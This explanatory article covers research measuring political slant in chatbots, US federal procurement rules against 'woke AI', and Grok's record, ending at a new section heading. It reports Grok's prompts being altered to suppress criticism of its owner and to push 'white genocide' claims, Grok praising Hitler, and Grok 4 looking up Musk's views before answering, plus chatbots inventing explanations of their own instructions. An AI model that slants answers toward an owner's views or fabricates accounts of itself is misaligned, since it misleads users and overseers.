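# Political bias in AI chatbots and the dispute over who controls their viewpoint

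## How a chatbot acquires a political slant, and the first studies that found one

Political bias, or slant, in an AI chatbot is a consistent tendency to favour one political side in its answers. Since 2023, researchers who put political questions to chatbots have mostly found that the answers lean left, resembling those of American liberals more than those of conservatives. Many conservatives see this as a fault that the companies built in or failed to correct, and President Trump's executive order of July 2025 used federal purchasing rules to counter it. Civil-society groups worry more that attempts to correct the slant will let officials, or an owner such as Elon Musk with his chatbot Grok, decide which views a chatbot favours. Researchers disagree about whether the tests used to detect slant measure anything that matters in ordinary use.

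Every chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. A political slant can enter or be changed at four points: the training text, the later fine-tuning, the system prompt, and the web pages the chatbot looks up before answering. Different people control each of these, so the source of a slant matters to the dispute over who controls a chatbot's viewpoint.

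### Where a slant can enter

A company first trains a base model only to predict text, using trillions of words from the web. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filtered versions of the archive supplied over 80% of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025). The company chooses the filters, but website owners can also post a notice asking AI crawlers to stay away. Nothing forces companies to comply, though the large ones generally have. Among 3,668 news outlets, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 58% of the politically neutral ones blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones.

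The text that models learn from seems to lean left, although that pattern alone should make new training text more partisan and, if anything, move it to the right. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three model families whose makers publish it. Only about 5% of the documents used for base models took a political side, but 1.7 to 2.6 times as many of those leaned left as leaned right. The researchers used other language models to classify the documents. When they checked the results against human labels, they found that the models had missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

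They also compared the positions in the data with the positions the models took on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The average correlation was 0.88, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because each correlation rests on only eight points. Every dataset also leaned the same way on every issue, so there was no model trained on right-leaning data for comparison. Ceron and colleagues say they cannot tell whether changing the text would change the answers.

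The company then fine-tunes the base model, training it further on example conversations, or on people's ratings of which of two answers they prefer, until it behaves like an assistant. The company has much more control at this stage because it picks the examples, hires the raters and writes their guidelines. These datasets are small, so a lopsided selection could have a large effect. In the one set of example conversations that Ceron and colleagues sampled, 3,289 documents leaned left and 523 leaned right.

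The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company places before the user's first message. Changing it is the quickest way to alter a chatbot's politics because it requires no training. Some chatbots give users a more limited form of this control through custom instructions and memory. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers used these functions to give ChatGPT statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked it eight questions on other subjects. Its answers shifted towards the politics implied by the statements. Without such statements, its answers were closest to those for left-leaning users.

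Many chatbots also search the web and base their answers on the results. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined about 366,000 citations from conversations in the spring of 2025, of which 9% pointed to news outlets. Left-leaning outlets received 14.5% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, 23.6% from Perplexity's and 26.3% from Google's. Right-leaning outlets never received more than 1.2%. Most of the rest went to centrist outlets, but Yang classified outlets by the party registration of the Twitter users who shared their links, which placed *The New York Times*, CNN and *The Guardian* in the centre. A conservative reader would probably class some of these outlets as left-leaning, which would increase the left's share.

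The company chooses the search system, and publishers can block it. Users also have some influence, perhaps without knowing it. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) compared queries from the left with queries from the right and found that, with every search component tested, each side's queries brought up documents that leaned further towards that side.

### An opinion poll for language models

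In 2023 outsiders could inspect very little of this in a commercial model, so they studied its answers instead. Companies have since replaced most of the models in the studies below, so these results are historical. Later tests cover the chatbots people use now.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put 1,498 multiple-choice questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The questions came from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and covered subjects from abortion to automation. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to every option rather than a single answer, so a model's response could be split 70% to 30% between two options, as a population's can. They then compared these distributions with the answers of the American public and of 60 demographic groups.

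Their measure of agreement, which they call alignment, takes account of the order of the options. A model that answers "a fair amount" where the public says "a great deal" is closer than one that answers "not at all". For each question,

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of options, leaving out refusal, and W is the Wasserstein distance: the least movement that turns one spread of answers into the other, counting the share of answers that moves and how many steps it goes. The final score is the average over all questions.

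Suppose a question has four ordered options, the model always picks the first, and the public splits evenly between the first and the second. Half of the model's probability has to move one step to match the public, so W is 0.5 and alignment is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83. A model that always picked the second option would get the same score. To score 1, a model would have to split its answers evenly between the first two options, as the public does.

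The table compares davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-003, which the company had fine-tuned with human feedback.

| Survey respondents | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The base model was about equally close to liberals (0.774) and to the very conservative (0.772). The tuned model, text-davinci-003, was closer to liberals than to the very conservative by 0.060, but it was further than the base model from every group in the table. Much of the reason seems to be that it typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, whereas people disagree, even within a party. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rate above 99%, higher than any large group of Democrats would. A model this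 one-sided loses points whichever popular answer it picks, as in the worked example. The evidence of a left lean is therefore the gap that opened between the two groups, not the general fall in scores. On a question with four options, that gap is less than a fifth of one step between answers.

Fine-tuning may have caused the gap, but the comparison does not isolate its effect, because the companies gave incomplete descriptions of how they made the models. The opinions of OpenAI's tuned models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated, high-income people. Santurkar and colleagues note that this roughly fits what OpenAI had published about its raters, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. They do not attribute the slant to the raters, because the data behind OpenAI's commercial models were not public. AI21's tuned model shifted much less, scoring 0.778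 with very conservative people and 0.788 with liberals. The slant also varied by subject, and on religion even text-davinci-003 came closer to conservatives.

Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group helped only modestly, and the differences between groups remained. Santurkar and colleagues warned against training models towards a higher score, describing their measure as "a probe rather than a benchmark". A model that matched public opinion perfectly would reproduce the public's prejudices, and no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion.

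### ChatGPT and its own idea of a Democrat

The study that brought the subject into the newspapers measured bias differently. *More human than human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2023) gave ChatGPT the Political Compass, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must agree or disagree with each statement, strongly or not, with no neutral option. The questionnaire normally places people on two axes, economic left to right and social libertarian to authoritarian. For their main test, Motoki and colleagues ignored the axes and collected ChatGPT's own answers, along with its answers when posing as an average Democrat and as an average Republican. They did this 100 times, with the statements in random order, and averaged the answers.

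They then ran a regression across the 62 statements, to see how well the answers of each persona predicted the default ones:

default answer = β₀ + β₁ × persona's answer + error

For the Democrat persona, the default answer was on average 0.838 points higher (β₁) for each one-point increase in the persona's answer on the four-point scale. The persona's answers accounted for about 92% of the variation in the default ones. For the Republican persona, β₁ was −0.193, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For the *radical* Republican persona, β₁ was −0.916, so the default answers tended to be lower where that persona's were higher.

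The researchers also checked whether the word "Democrat" produces answers like the default on any subject. They repeated the exercise with 62 non-political questions, and both personas matched the default about equally well. The default answers had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a supporter of Lula, the left-wing president, in Brazil, and 0.98 with those of a Labour supporter in Britain. The researchers could not say whether the cause lay in the training data or the algorithm.

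The study's weakness is that it compared ChatGPT's answers with those ChatGPT gave when posing as a Democrat or a Republican, not with answers from real ones. Stuart Armstrong, of the start-up Aligned AI, objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study measuring political bias in ChatGPT* that a model bad at posing as people could look biased without being so. One of the study's own checks lends his objection some support. When ChatGPT posed as a member of the military, its answers were closer to the Democrat's than to the Republican's, although American veterans lean Republican. Motoki and colleagues took this as further evidence of bias, but it could equally mean that the impersonations were poor, and the method depends on good ones. Armstrong also pointed out that some politicised questions have correct answers, so a lean might reflect accuracy or error on the facts.

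The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised the study more harshly in AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* (2023). They wrote that it had tested text-davinci-003, an older model that ChatGPT did not use, rather than ChatGPT itself. A single prompt asked for the model's own answer, the Democrat's and the Republican's, in that order. When another critic, Colin Fraser, swapped the two parties, the model's "own" answers agreed with the Republican's most of the time. If that holds up, it almost entirely undermines the headline result, because randomising the order of the statements does not correct for the order of the parties. A follow-up by Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) answered the complaint about the wrong model by testing the paid version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4.

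### Eleven tests and 24 chatbots

A result from one questionnaire, one model and one prompt may not hold for others. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, used several of each. Around the turn of 2024, he gave 11 political orientation tests, ten times each, to 24 chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Llama and Qwen. He randomly varied the wording around each question and asked every question in a new conversation, which avoids one of the faults Narayanan and Kapoor had found in the earlier study.

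Most of the tests placed most of the models left of centre. On the Political Compass, whose axes run from −10 to 10, the models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social one, towards the libertarian end. The clear exception was the Nolan Test, which put most of the same models in the centre. Rozado had no explanation for this, but it at least suggests that the tests do not all measure the same thing.

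Rozado also gave the tests to five base models to find out where the lean came from. They scored near the centre, but this doesn't show that fine-tuning caused the lean, because answers picked at random also score there and the base models often produced nonsense. On average, 42% of their responses were unusable. When Rozado checked the software that sorted the remaining answers, it agreed with his own reading only 56% of the time, compared with 93% for the chatbots. He calls the result inconclusive, and that seems right. Ceron and colleagues later got a clearer signal by collecting 2,160 answers to each statement, using many wordings. Most of their base models already leaned the same way as the finished ones, though more weakly. Together, the two studies make it plausible, but don't prove, that the lean starts in the training text and that fine-tuning strengthens or exposes it.

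Rozado did show how easily fine-tuning *can* shift a model's politics. He took GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, and trained it further on conservative magazines such as *National Review*, excerpts from writers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton, and right-leaning answers he had the model itself generate. The material totaled 31,848 snippets, or 6.8 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), a tiny amount compared with what a base model learns from. The resulting model, RightWingGPT, scored on the right in the tests. LeftWingGPT, trained on a similar amount of left-leaning material, moved left.

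Rozado says his results are not evidence that any company put a slant in on purpose, though critics of the companies could read his experiment as a demonstration of how they did it. The lean could be an unintended result of the instructions given to raters, or of cultural norms that a model extends to political questions. He also considers whether other companies' models inherited the lean by training on ChatGPT's output, but doubts that this could account for all 24. The experiment did show that one academic with a modest budget could give a widely used model a new political position.

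### The forced-choice objection

All three studies asked models to pick from a list, and people seldom talk to chatbots that way. Narayanan and Kapoor instead asked ChatGPT for its opinion on each of the 62 Political Compass statements. GPT-4 declined to give one on 52 of them, and GPT-3.5 on 33. When they made it choose an option, both versions gave a direct answer about 80% of the time. On this view, much of what the tests record results from forcing the model to answer.

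Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested this objection experimentally in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They found 12 earlier papers that had used the Political Compass on language models, ten of which had forced the models to choose an answer. They then gave ten models the list of options without pressing them to pick one. Four of the models, including three versions of GPT, never gave a valid answer. The researchers then increased the pressure in steps, up to telling the model that the user would lose his job and his grandmother would die. Some models complied more as the pressure rose, others stopped answering, and the two GPT-4 versions barely changed.

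Small changes of wording also mattered. When the prompt told GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement, its position moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), a greater distance than the Political Compass website put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small open model, to write opinion pieces and similar texts on each of the 62 statements. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the statements in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed with them in writing, and Mistral did the same with 23. About two thirds of the changes on economic questions went from left to right, which suggests that the quiz overstated the two models' economic lean. But every reversal ran from agreement to disagreement, so a general habit of disagreeing in essays may explain part of the shift.

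Rozado replied to the charge of randomness by pointing out that his scores varied little between repetitions (the median variation was about 8%) and leaned the same way across models and tests. When he dropped the request to pick an answer and allowed longer replies, the chatbots' results barely changed, though more replies were unusable. Experiments by Röttger and colleagues partly support him, since both GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings of the multiple-choice prompt. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the consistency of Rozado's results across tests as a reason for using the Political Compass, but concedes that fixed choices miss much of what a model would write in free text.

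The reply is convincing about the direction of the lean in these old models. It is much less convincing about the size, which changed when the verb changed, and it does not address the complaint about real use. Rozado accepts that complaint as the more valid one and asks for studies of open-ended answers. Santurkar and colleagues had also left open whether a lean in multiple-choice answers would appear in conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that answering that question requires records of what people ask chatbots and what the chatbots reply, which outside researchers did not have, and they called on the companies to publish transparency reports.

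## The conservative case and the federal rules on "woke AI"

President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, cites three incidents rather than any of these studies. One AI model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers in pictures. Another had refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, though it made them for other races. A third had told a user not to "misgender" someone even if that was necessary to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first incident, at least, avoids the main weakness of the questionnaires, because it can be checked against historical fact, whereas people dispute where the political centre lies.

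### Why conservatives object

Trump argued that Americans of all ages need reliable answers from AI because it will play a critical role in how they learn, get information and go about their daily lives. In his view, developers who build a social agenda into a model can make its answers less accurate. He meant diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), the usual name for programmes meant to improve the representation and treatment of minorities and women. By his account, DEI in AI includes suppressing or distorting facts about race and sex, and building in concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

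At the signing, Trump said Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). David Sacks, the White House adviser who designed the order with his colleague Sriram Krishnan, told reporters that "DEI is the main one" among the biases it targeted.

In its AI action plan, released the same day, the administration asked for systems free from "top-down ideological bias". Much of the complaint is about "top-down" control, because a handful of companies choose the training examples, the raters' guidelines and the system prompts for the chatbots that most people use. Readers who dislike a newspaper's slant can buy another paper, but switching chatbots will not help much if those companies share an outlook. Rozado's finding that most of 24 chatbots leaned left on most tests fits this worry, although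 it does not show why they did.

Google's Gemini generated the pictures of popes and Vikings in February 2024, and Google stopped it from generating images of people that same month. Google said it had tuned the model to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range would be wrong. This is probably the best evidence for the conservative case, because a company made a deliberate choice about representation and that choice made the images inaccurate. It is weaker evidence of political bias in written answers. Google withdrew the feature well before any federal rule required it to.

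AI scholars told Michigan Public (2025) that there was no proof that any company had designed a major chatbot to favour liberals. They said left-of-centre answers often depend on how the user frames the question or which part of the internet the system is summarising. The Gemini episode is compatible with this, because Google could tune its pictures for diversity without intending to promote a party's positions on tax or immigration.

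James Agresti, of the research group Just Facts, has tried to test the complaint about accuracy directly. *Artificial Ignorance* (Welborn, 2026), published on the conservative site HotAir, excerpts an article in which he describes giving ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude 100 multiple-choice questions written to draw out falsehoods from the left and from the right. Each question is supposed to have a correct answer, so the test measures errors rather than opinions, and the conservative argument depends on evidence of errors.

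The results of such a test depend heavily on who picks the questions. Agresti asked what share of American households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty on an average day. The answer is less than 1%, and all four chatbots got it right. The answer would have been much higher if he had asked about food insecurity over a whole year, and people on the other political side might have answered it wrong.

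### What the order requires

The order covers only what the government buys. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace, but that it has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. A company can still sell a slanted chatbot to the public. The best defence against the charge of censorship is that the government, as a customer, may decide what it pays for, though critics dispute this on free-speech grounds. The order could still affect the chatbots the public uses, because the government is the technology industry's biggest buyer, as Axios noted, and a company may not want to maintain two versions of its model.

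Agencies may buy only language models that meet two Unbiased AI Principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The second principle is ideological neutrality. Models must be nonpartisan and must not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into the answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

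Without the exception for what users ask for, an official who requested the strongest conservative argument against a carbon tax, or the strongest progressive argument for one, would be asking the model to break the rule. The exception for judgments that users can readily see is broader. Trump told the budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality requirement by being open about ideological judgments, for example by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications or its test results. Read literally, this would let a company keep some ideological judgments in its model as long as it published them, although the model would still have to be a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool overall.

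The word "intentionally" also narrows the rule. A political lean that came from the training text, or from young, college-educated raters, would not violate the ban on encoding judgments if nobody intended it. The early studies could not establish intent. To act against an unintended lean, an agency would have to rely on the vaguer demand for neutrality or show that the answers were untrue.

The order's principles bind only language models, which it defines by their ability to produce natural-language responses, but its leading example, the Gemini scandal, was about pictures. Trump left it to the budget office to say when agencies should apply the principles to other kinds of AI.

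Each new contract for a language model must require compliance with the principles. If the vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the violation within a reasonable period, the agency can terminate the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the system.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, called neutrality "an impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use for its own ends. Parts of the order seem designed to answer the charge that the standard is impossible. They required the guidance to account for technical limitations, avoid "over-prescription" and let vendors comply in different ways. Those provisions make the rule easier to comply with but no clearer. The order gives DEI as an example of an ideological dogma but does not define the term.

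### The budget office asks for documents

Trump gave the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 120 days to tell agencies how to apply the principles. Its director, Russell Vought, signed memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on 11 December, three weeks late. Vought left out the words "such as DEI" when he restated the neutrality principle, so the memo contains no example of a forbidden dogma.

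Vought's approach was to make agencies collect documents. Every vendor of a language model must supply at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores;
- guides or tutorials for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

Developers commonly write the first three for their ordinary customers already, so meeting the minimum probably takes little extra work. Meeting it also gives an agency little information about political slant.

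Depending on how it plans to use a model, an agency can choose to ask for more revealing material. This includes the system prompt, the kinds of output that the vendor's filters block, any changes the vendor made to comply with foreign regulations, and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. One example Vought gave of such a test was prompt pairs, in which a tester gives a model matching requests from the two political sides and compares the answers. He suggested that chatbots for the public might need more documentation, and that neutrality would matter less than truthfulness in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

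Vought set no passing score on any test. The law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) that the guidance does not prohibit the purchase of any particular AI. Each agency has to decide for itself whether the documents show compliance, so two agencies could read the same model card and reach opposite conclusions.

To make the rule enforceable, Vought told agencies to write the documentation requirements into contracts as conditions of eligibility and payment. A vendor that refuses to correct a breach can then lose the contract. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement procedures. They should add the new terms to existing contracts where practical, and at the latest before using an option to extend.

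The memo's exemptions are broad. It does not bind national security systems, although Vought encouraged agencies to apply it to them where possible. It does not cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration, and agencies need not apply it to models they get free under an open-source licence. Agencies should apply the guidance to image generators where practicable. The memo expires after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise, but the executive order has no expiry date.

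### Three versions of a contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can use, so its standard wording reaches many vendors. Its first attempt at an AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March 2026 and was stricter than the order in some respects. It named DEI again. It also banned contractors from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments but left out the exception for judgments that the user asks for or can see. Read literally, the clause could have made it risky to sell a model that would draft a partisan speech on request. But it required contractors only to make "commercial efforts" towards neutrality, not to guarantee it.

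GSA also reserved the right to test each system at any time with its own benchmarks, which it had no obligation to disclose. A vendor could fail a neutrality test without learning what the questions were. One reasonable argument for secrecy is that a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass them. But secrecy also prevents anyone outside the government from checking whether the test itself is politically biased.

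The technology trade group TechNet (2026) objected that the draft would force contractors to build and maintain a separate product for the government. It expected this to hurt new and small AI companies most, because they are the least able to depart from their standard commercial terms.

GSA published a second draft on 17 June. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, it dropped the reference to DEI and prohibited manipulation in favour of any "ideological dogma". It also listed ways a contractor might introduce such content: the selection of training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents, system prompts and other settings. Researchers think a slant can enter at these same points, so this draft reflected how models work more accurately than the first. It was also harder to comply with, because most contractors control only some of those points. But it gave vendors written notice and a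 chance to fix a breach before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

GSA received 79 comments by the August deadline, many from companies that sell software built on someone else's model. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were particularly worried about third-party and open models. Anyone can download and modify an open model, and its publisher may have no dealings with the government. The publisher could not meet the clause's obligations, nor could the contractor take responsibility for training it had no part in. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents contractors, wrote that companies in this position "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

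Industry groups disagreed about whether to keep the principles. The Information Technology Industry Council wanted GSA to delete them. Its senior vice president, Megan Petersen, said that without clear definitions contractors would face "an impossible performance standard" (Washington Technology, *Palantir calls on GSA to withdraw draft AI acquisition rule*, 2026). The Professional Services Council asked GSA to keep them but publish its benchmarks and scoring criteria, and to open any changes to public comment. This would have dealt with the secrecy, but somebody would still have had to decide what a neutral answer looks like. Four civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), also asked GSA to delete the principles (EPIC, 2026).

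Palantir, a data-analytics company that sells to the government, went furthest and told GSA to withdraw the whole clause. A small-government conservative could make the same objections. Palantir argued that GSA was claiming a power Congress had never given it over matters of "vast economic and political significance", and was breaking a federal law that limits how far contracts may depart from ordinary commercial practice. It also warned that agencies would buy its products through other channels, which would defeat the administration's aim of consolidating purchases at GSA.

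The argument from commercial practice looks stronger than the one from congressional authority. GSA was setting terms for contracts it negotiates, which is a more modest power than regulating an industry. But the draft included terms that ordinary customers do not usually demand, such as answering for another company's training choices.

The final text, which GSA released at the end of September, gave the critics much of what they wanted. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the main provisions. Contractors must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM [large language model]" to prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" when it answers factual questions, which is close to the order's truth-seeking principle. The final text drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and most of the language about unbiased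 AI principles.

| Provision | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological content | No manipulation for "dogmas such as" DEI; no encoded partisan judgments | No manipulation for "ideological dogma"; DEI not named | No ban |
| Government tests | At any time, with its own benchmarks | At any time, with its own benchmarks | Kept, and still cover "unsolicited ideological content" |
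| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's share of removal costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped | At most 25% of the affected order |

The government gave up less than the change of wording suggests. It may still assess a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". It may also suspend the model "at any time", whereas the June draft tied suspension to performance problems. A vendor could therefore satisfy every stated duty and still have its model suspended because an official disliked the test results. Contractors must also report, within seven days, any material change that materially increases bias in the model's output.

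Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah". She told Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, that the changes "reflect how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Although the clause no longer lists the principles, contractors must still hand over documentation and testing methods tied to them on request. Corynne McSherry is legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, another of the four civil-liberties groups. She accepted that the government should test for bias but said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant.

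The clause became mandatory on 19 October 2026. It applies when the government buys a chatbot or another product in which a language model is a material feature, but not when a contractor only uses one internally, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that stays in effect as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. The executive order and OMB's memo remain in force, and other agencies still have to require compliance with the principles in their contracts. Some may choose stricter wording than GSA's.

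### Enforcement so far

No agency appears to have dropped a vendor for breaking the bias rules, but that is weak evidence of how strictly agencies will apply them. The contract terms are recent, vendors get time to correct a breach, and an agency that quietly chooses another product leaves little record of its reasons. In September 2025 Josh Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's purchasing arm, told IT Brew (2025) that it would not "make sense" to negotiate over the order before OMB had issued its guidance. He added that the model makers already knew what the government expected. If companies adjusted their models in response, the order could have had an effect without any terminations.

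In early 2026, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company clashed with the Department of Defense, which wanted to use its model for "all lawful purposes", according to the law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The reported dispute was not about political bias. A similar provision in GSA's March draft would have given the government a licence for any lawful purpose and barred AI systems from refusing requests based on a company's own discretionary policies. GSA removed that provision from the June draft, according to EPIC.

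Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has been the clearest test of whether the government enforces its rules even-handedly. Axios (2025) reported that in August 2025 more than 30 advocacy groups asked OMB to keep Grok out of federal agencies, arguing that it was ideologically biased and so violated Trump's own order. Most of the groups oppose many of Trump's policies, which gave them a motive to use the order against an ally's product, but that doesn't make their complaint wrong. GSA went ahead with an agreement that lets agencies buy Grok through March 2027, according to a Public Citizen statement published by Common Dreams. In a second letter, Public Citizen (2025) said that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, had acknowledged in testimony that Grok's reported behaviour contradicted the order.

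If Kratsios did say that, the administration bought a product that one of its senior officials thought fell short of its standard. But GSA made the agreement before OMB issued the memo that set the contract requirements, and under the memo agencies should revise earlier contracts only where practicable. An extension of the deal beyond March 2027 would be a better test, because agencies should add the memo's terms before using an option to extend.

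## Musk's Grok and the case against control by owners and officials

Musk proposed his own chatbot as the answer to the slant that conservatives complain about. In April 2023, about half a year before Grok's release, he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that ChatGPT "is being trained to be politically correct" (Fortune, 2023). He promised a rival, then called TruthGPT, that would be a "maximum truth-seeking AI". He described political correctness as "another way of saying untruthful things" and said that training AI to deceive was "the path to dystopia" (SFist, 2023). His complaint was about honesty as much as politics. A company that teaches a model to avoid true statements because they offend people has taught it to deceive, and deception becomes more dangerous as models become more capable.

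Musk also blames the training text. According to Maginative, he posted in July 2025 that the internet holds a "vast mountain" of left-wing rubbish and a much smaller right-wing one, because "the right doesn't write very much". Ceron and colleagues' counts of partisan documents support him on the direction of the imbalance. Leaving the slant alone is also a choice, because if the text is lopsided, a company that does nothing may end up selling a left-leaning model.

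This is a good argument for some correction, but somebody has to decide what counts as an error. In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this objectively false and accused his chatbot of "parroting legacy media". Grok's answer matched the main academic and official counts of deadly attacks, although these counts depend on how researchers classify an attacker's motives. A few days later Musk said he would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain Grok on the result.

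### Grok's record

The first well-known change to Grok's instructions came in February 2025, when someone at xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Users found out because the instruction appeared in the reasoning Grok displays before an answer. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed a former OpenAI employee for pushing the change without approval (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

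On 14 May 2025 Grok began telling users of X, Musk's social network, about "white genocide" in South Africa, often when they had asked about something else. Musk, who grew up there, has promoted similar claims. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. According to the company's statement in IT-Online, the change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". xAI did not name the person responsible. When users asked Grok for an explanation, it said it had been instructed to accept the genocide claim as real. Chatbots often invent such details, so this is poor evidence of the prompt's actual wording.

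The Decoder (2025) reported that the company promised to publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, review changes before they took effect, and monitor Grok's answers. The May change was easy to catch because it disrupted unrelated conversations. An instruction that affected only answers on one political subject could have lasted much longer.

In early July xAI changed Grok's published prompt, and nobody called this change unauthorised. The company told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Users soon reported that Grok's answers had moved to the right. In one reply, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a non-profit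 that demonstrates what AI can do, attributed the shift to the new prompt (Fortune, 2025).

On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised for the "horrific behavior" and blamed "deprecated code" that had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The Post Millennial quoted a company statement dating the faulty update to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. By the company's account, old instructions had slipped back into the system prompt and led Grok to copy the tone of the posts it was answering. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please", PC Gamer reported.

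An accident plausibly explains the praise of Hitler, which only harmed xAI, but it explains the whole episode less convincingly. The Decoder noted that the outdated instructions also told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements. xAI had deliberately published much the same advice a few days earlier.

That week xAI also released a new model, Grok 4, and users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. The programmer Simon Willison bought a subscription to check, and described his test in *Grok* (2025). He asked for a one-word answer on whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and on his first attempt it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder reported that other users saw similar searches when they asked about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not when they asked about the best type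 of mango.

Here the slant entered through the web search, and there is no evidence that anyone ordered it. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, identified itself as xAI's product, and searched for what the company or Musk had said so that it could agree. Willison (2025) found in the published changes that the company then added a line to the system prompt requiring answers to come from "your independent analysis". Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) describes the searches as more revealing than the Hitler posts. If xAI's explanation is right, the searches are weak evidence of deliberate propaganda, but they suggest that a model can favour its owner's views without being told to. A rule against intentional bias is less likely to prevent this kind of influence.

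### How well the owner's control works

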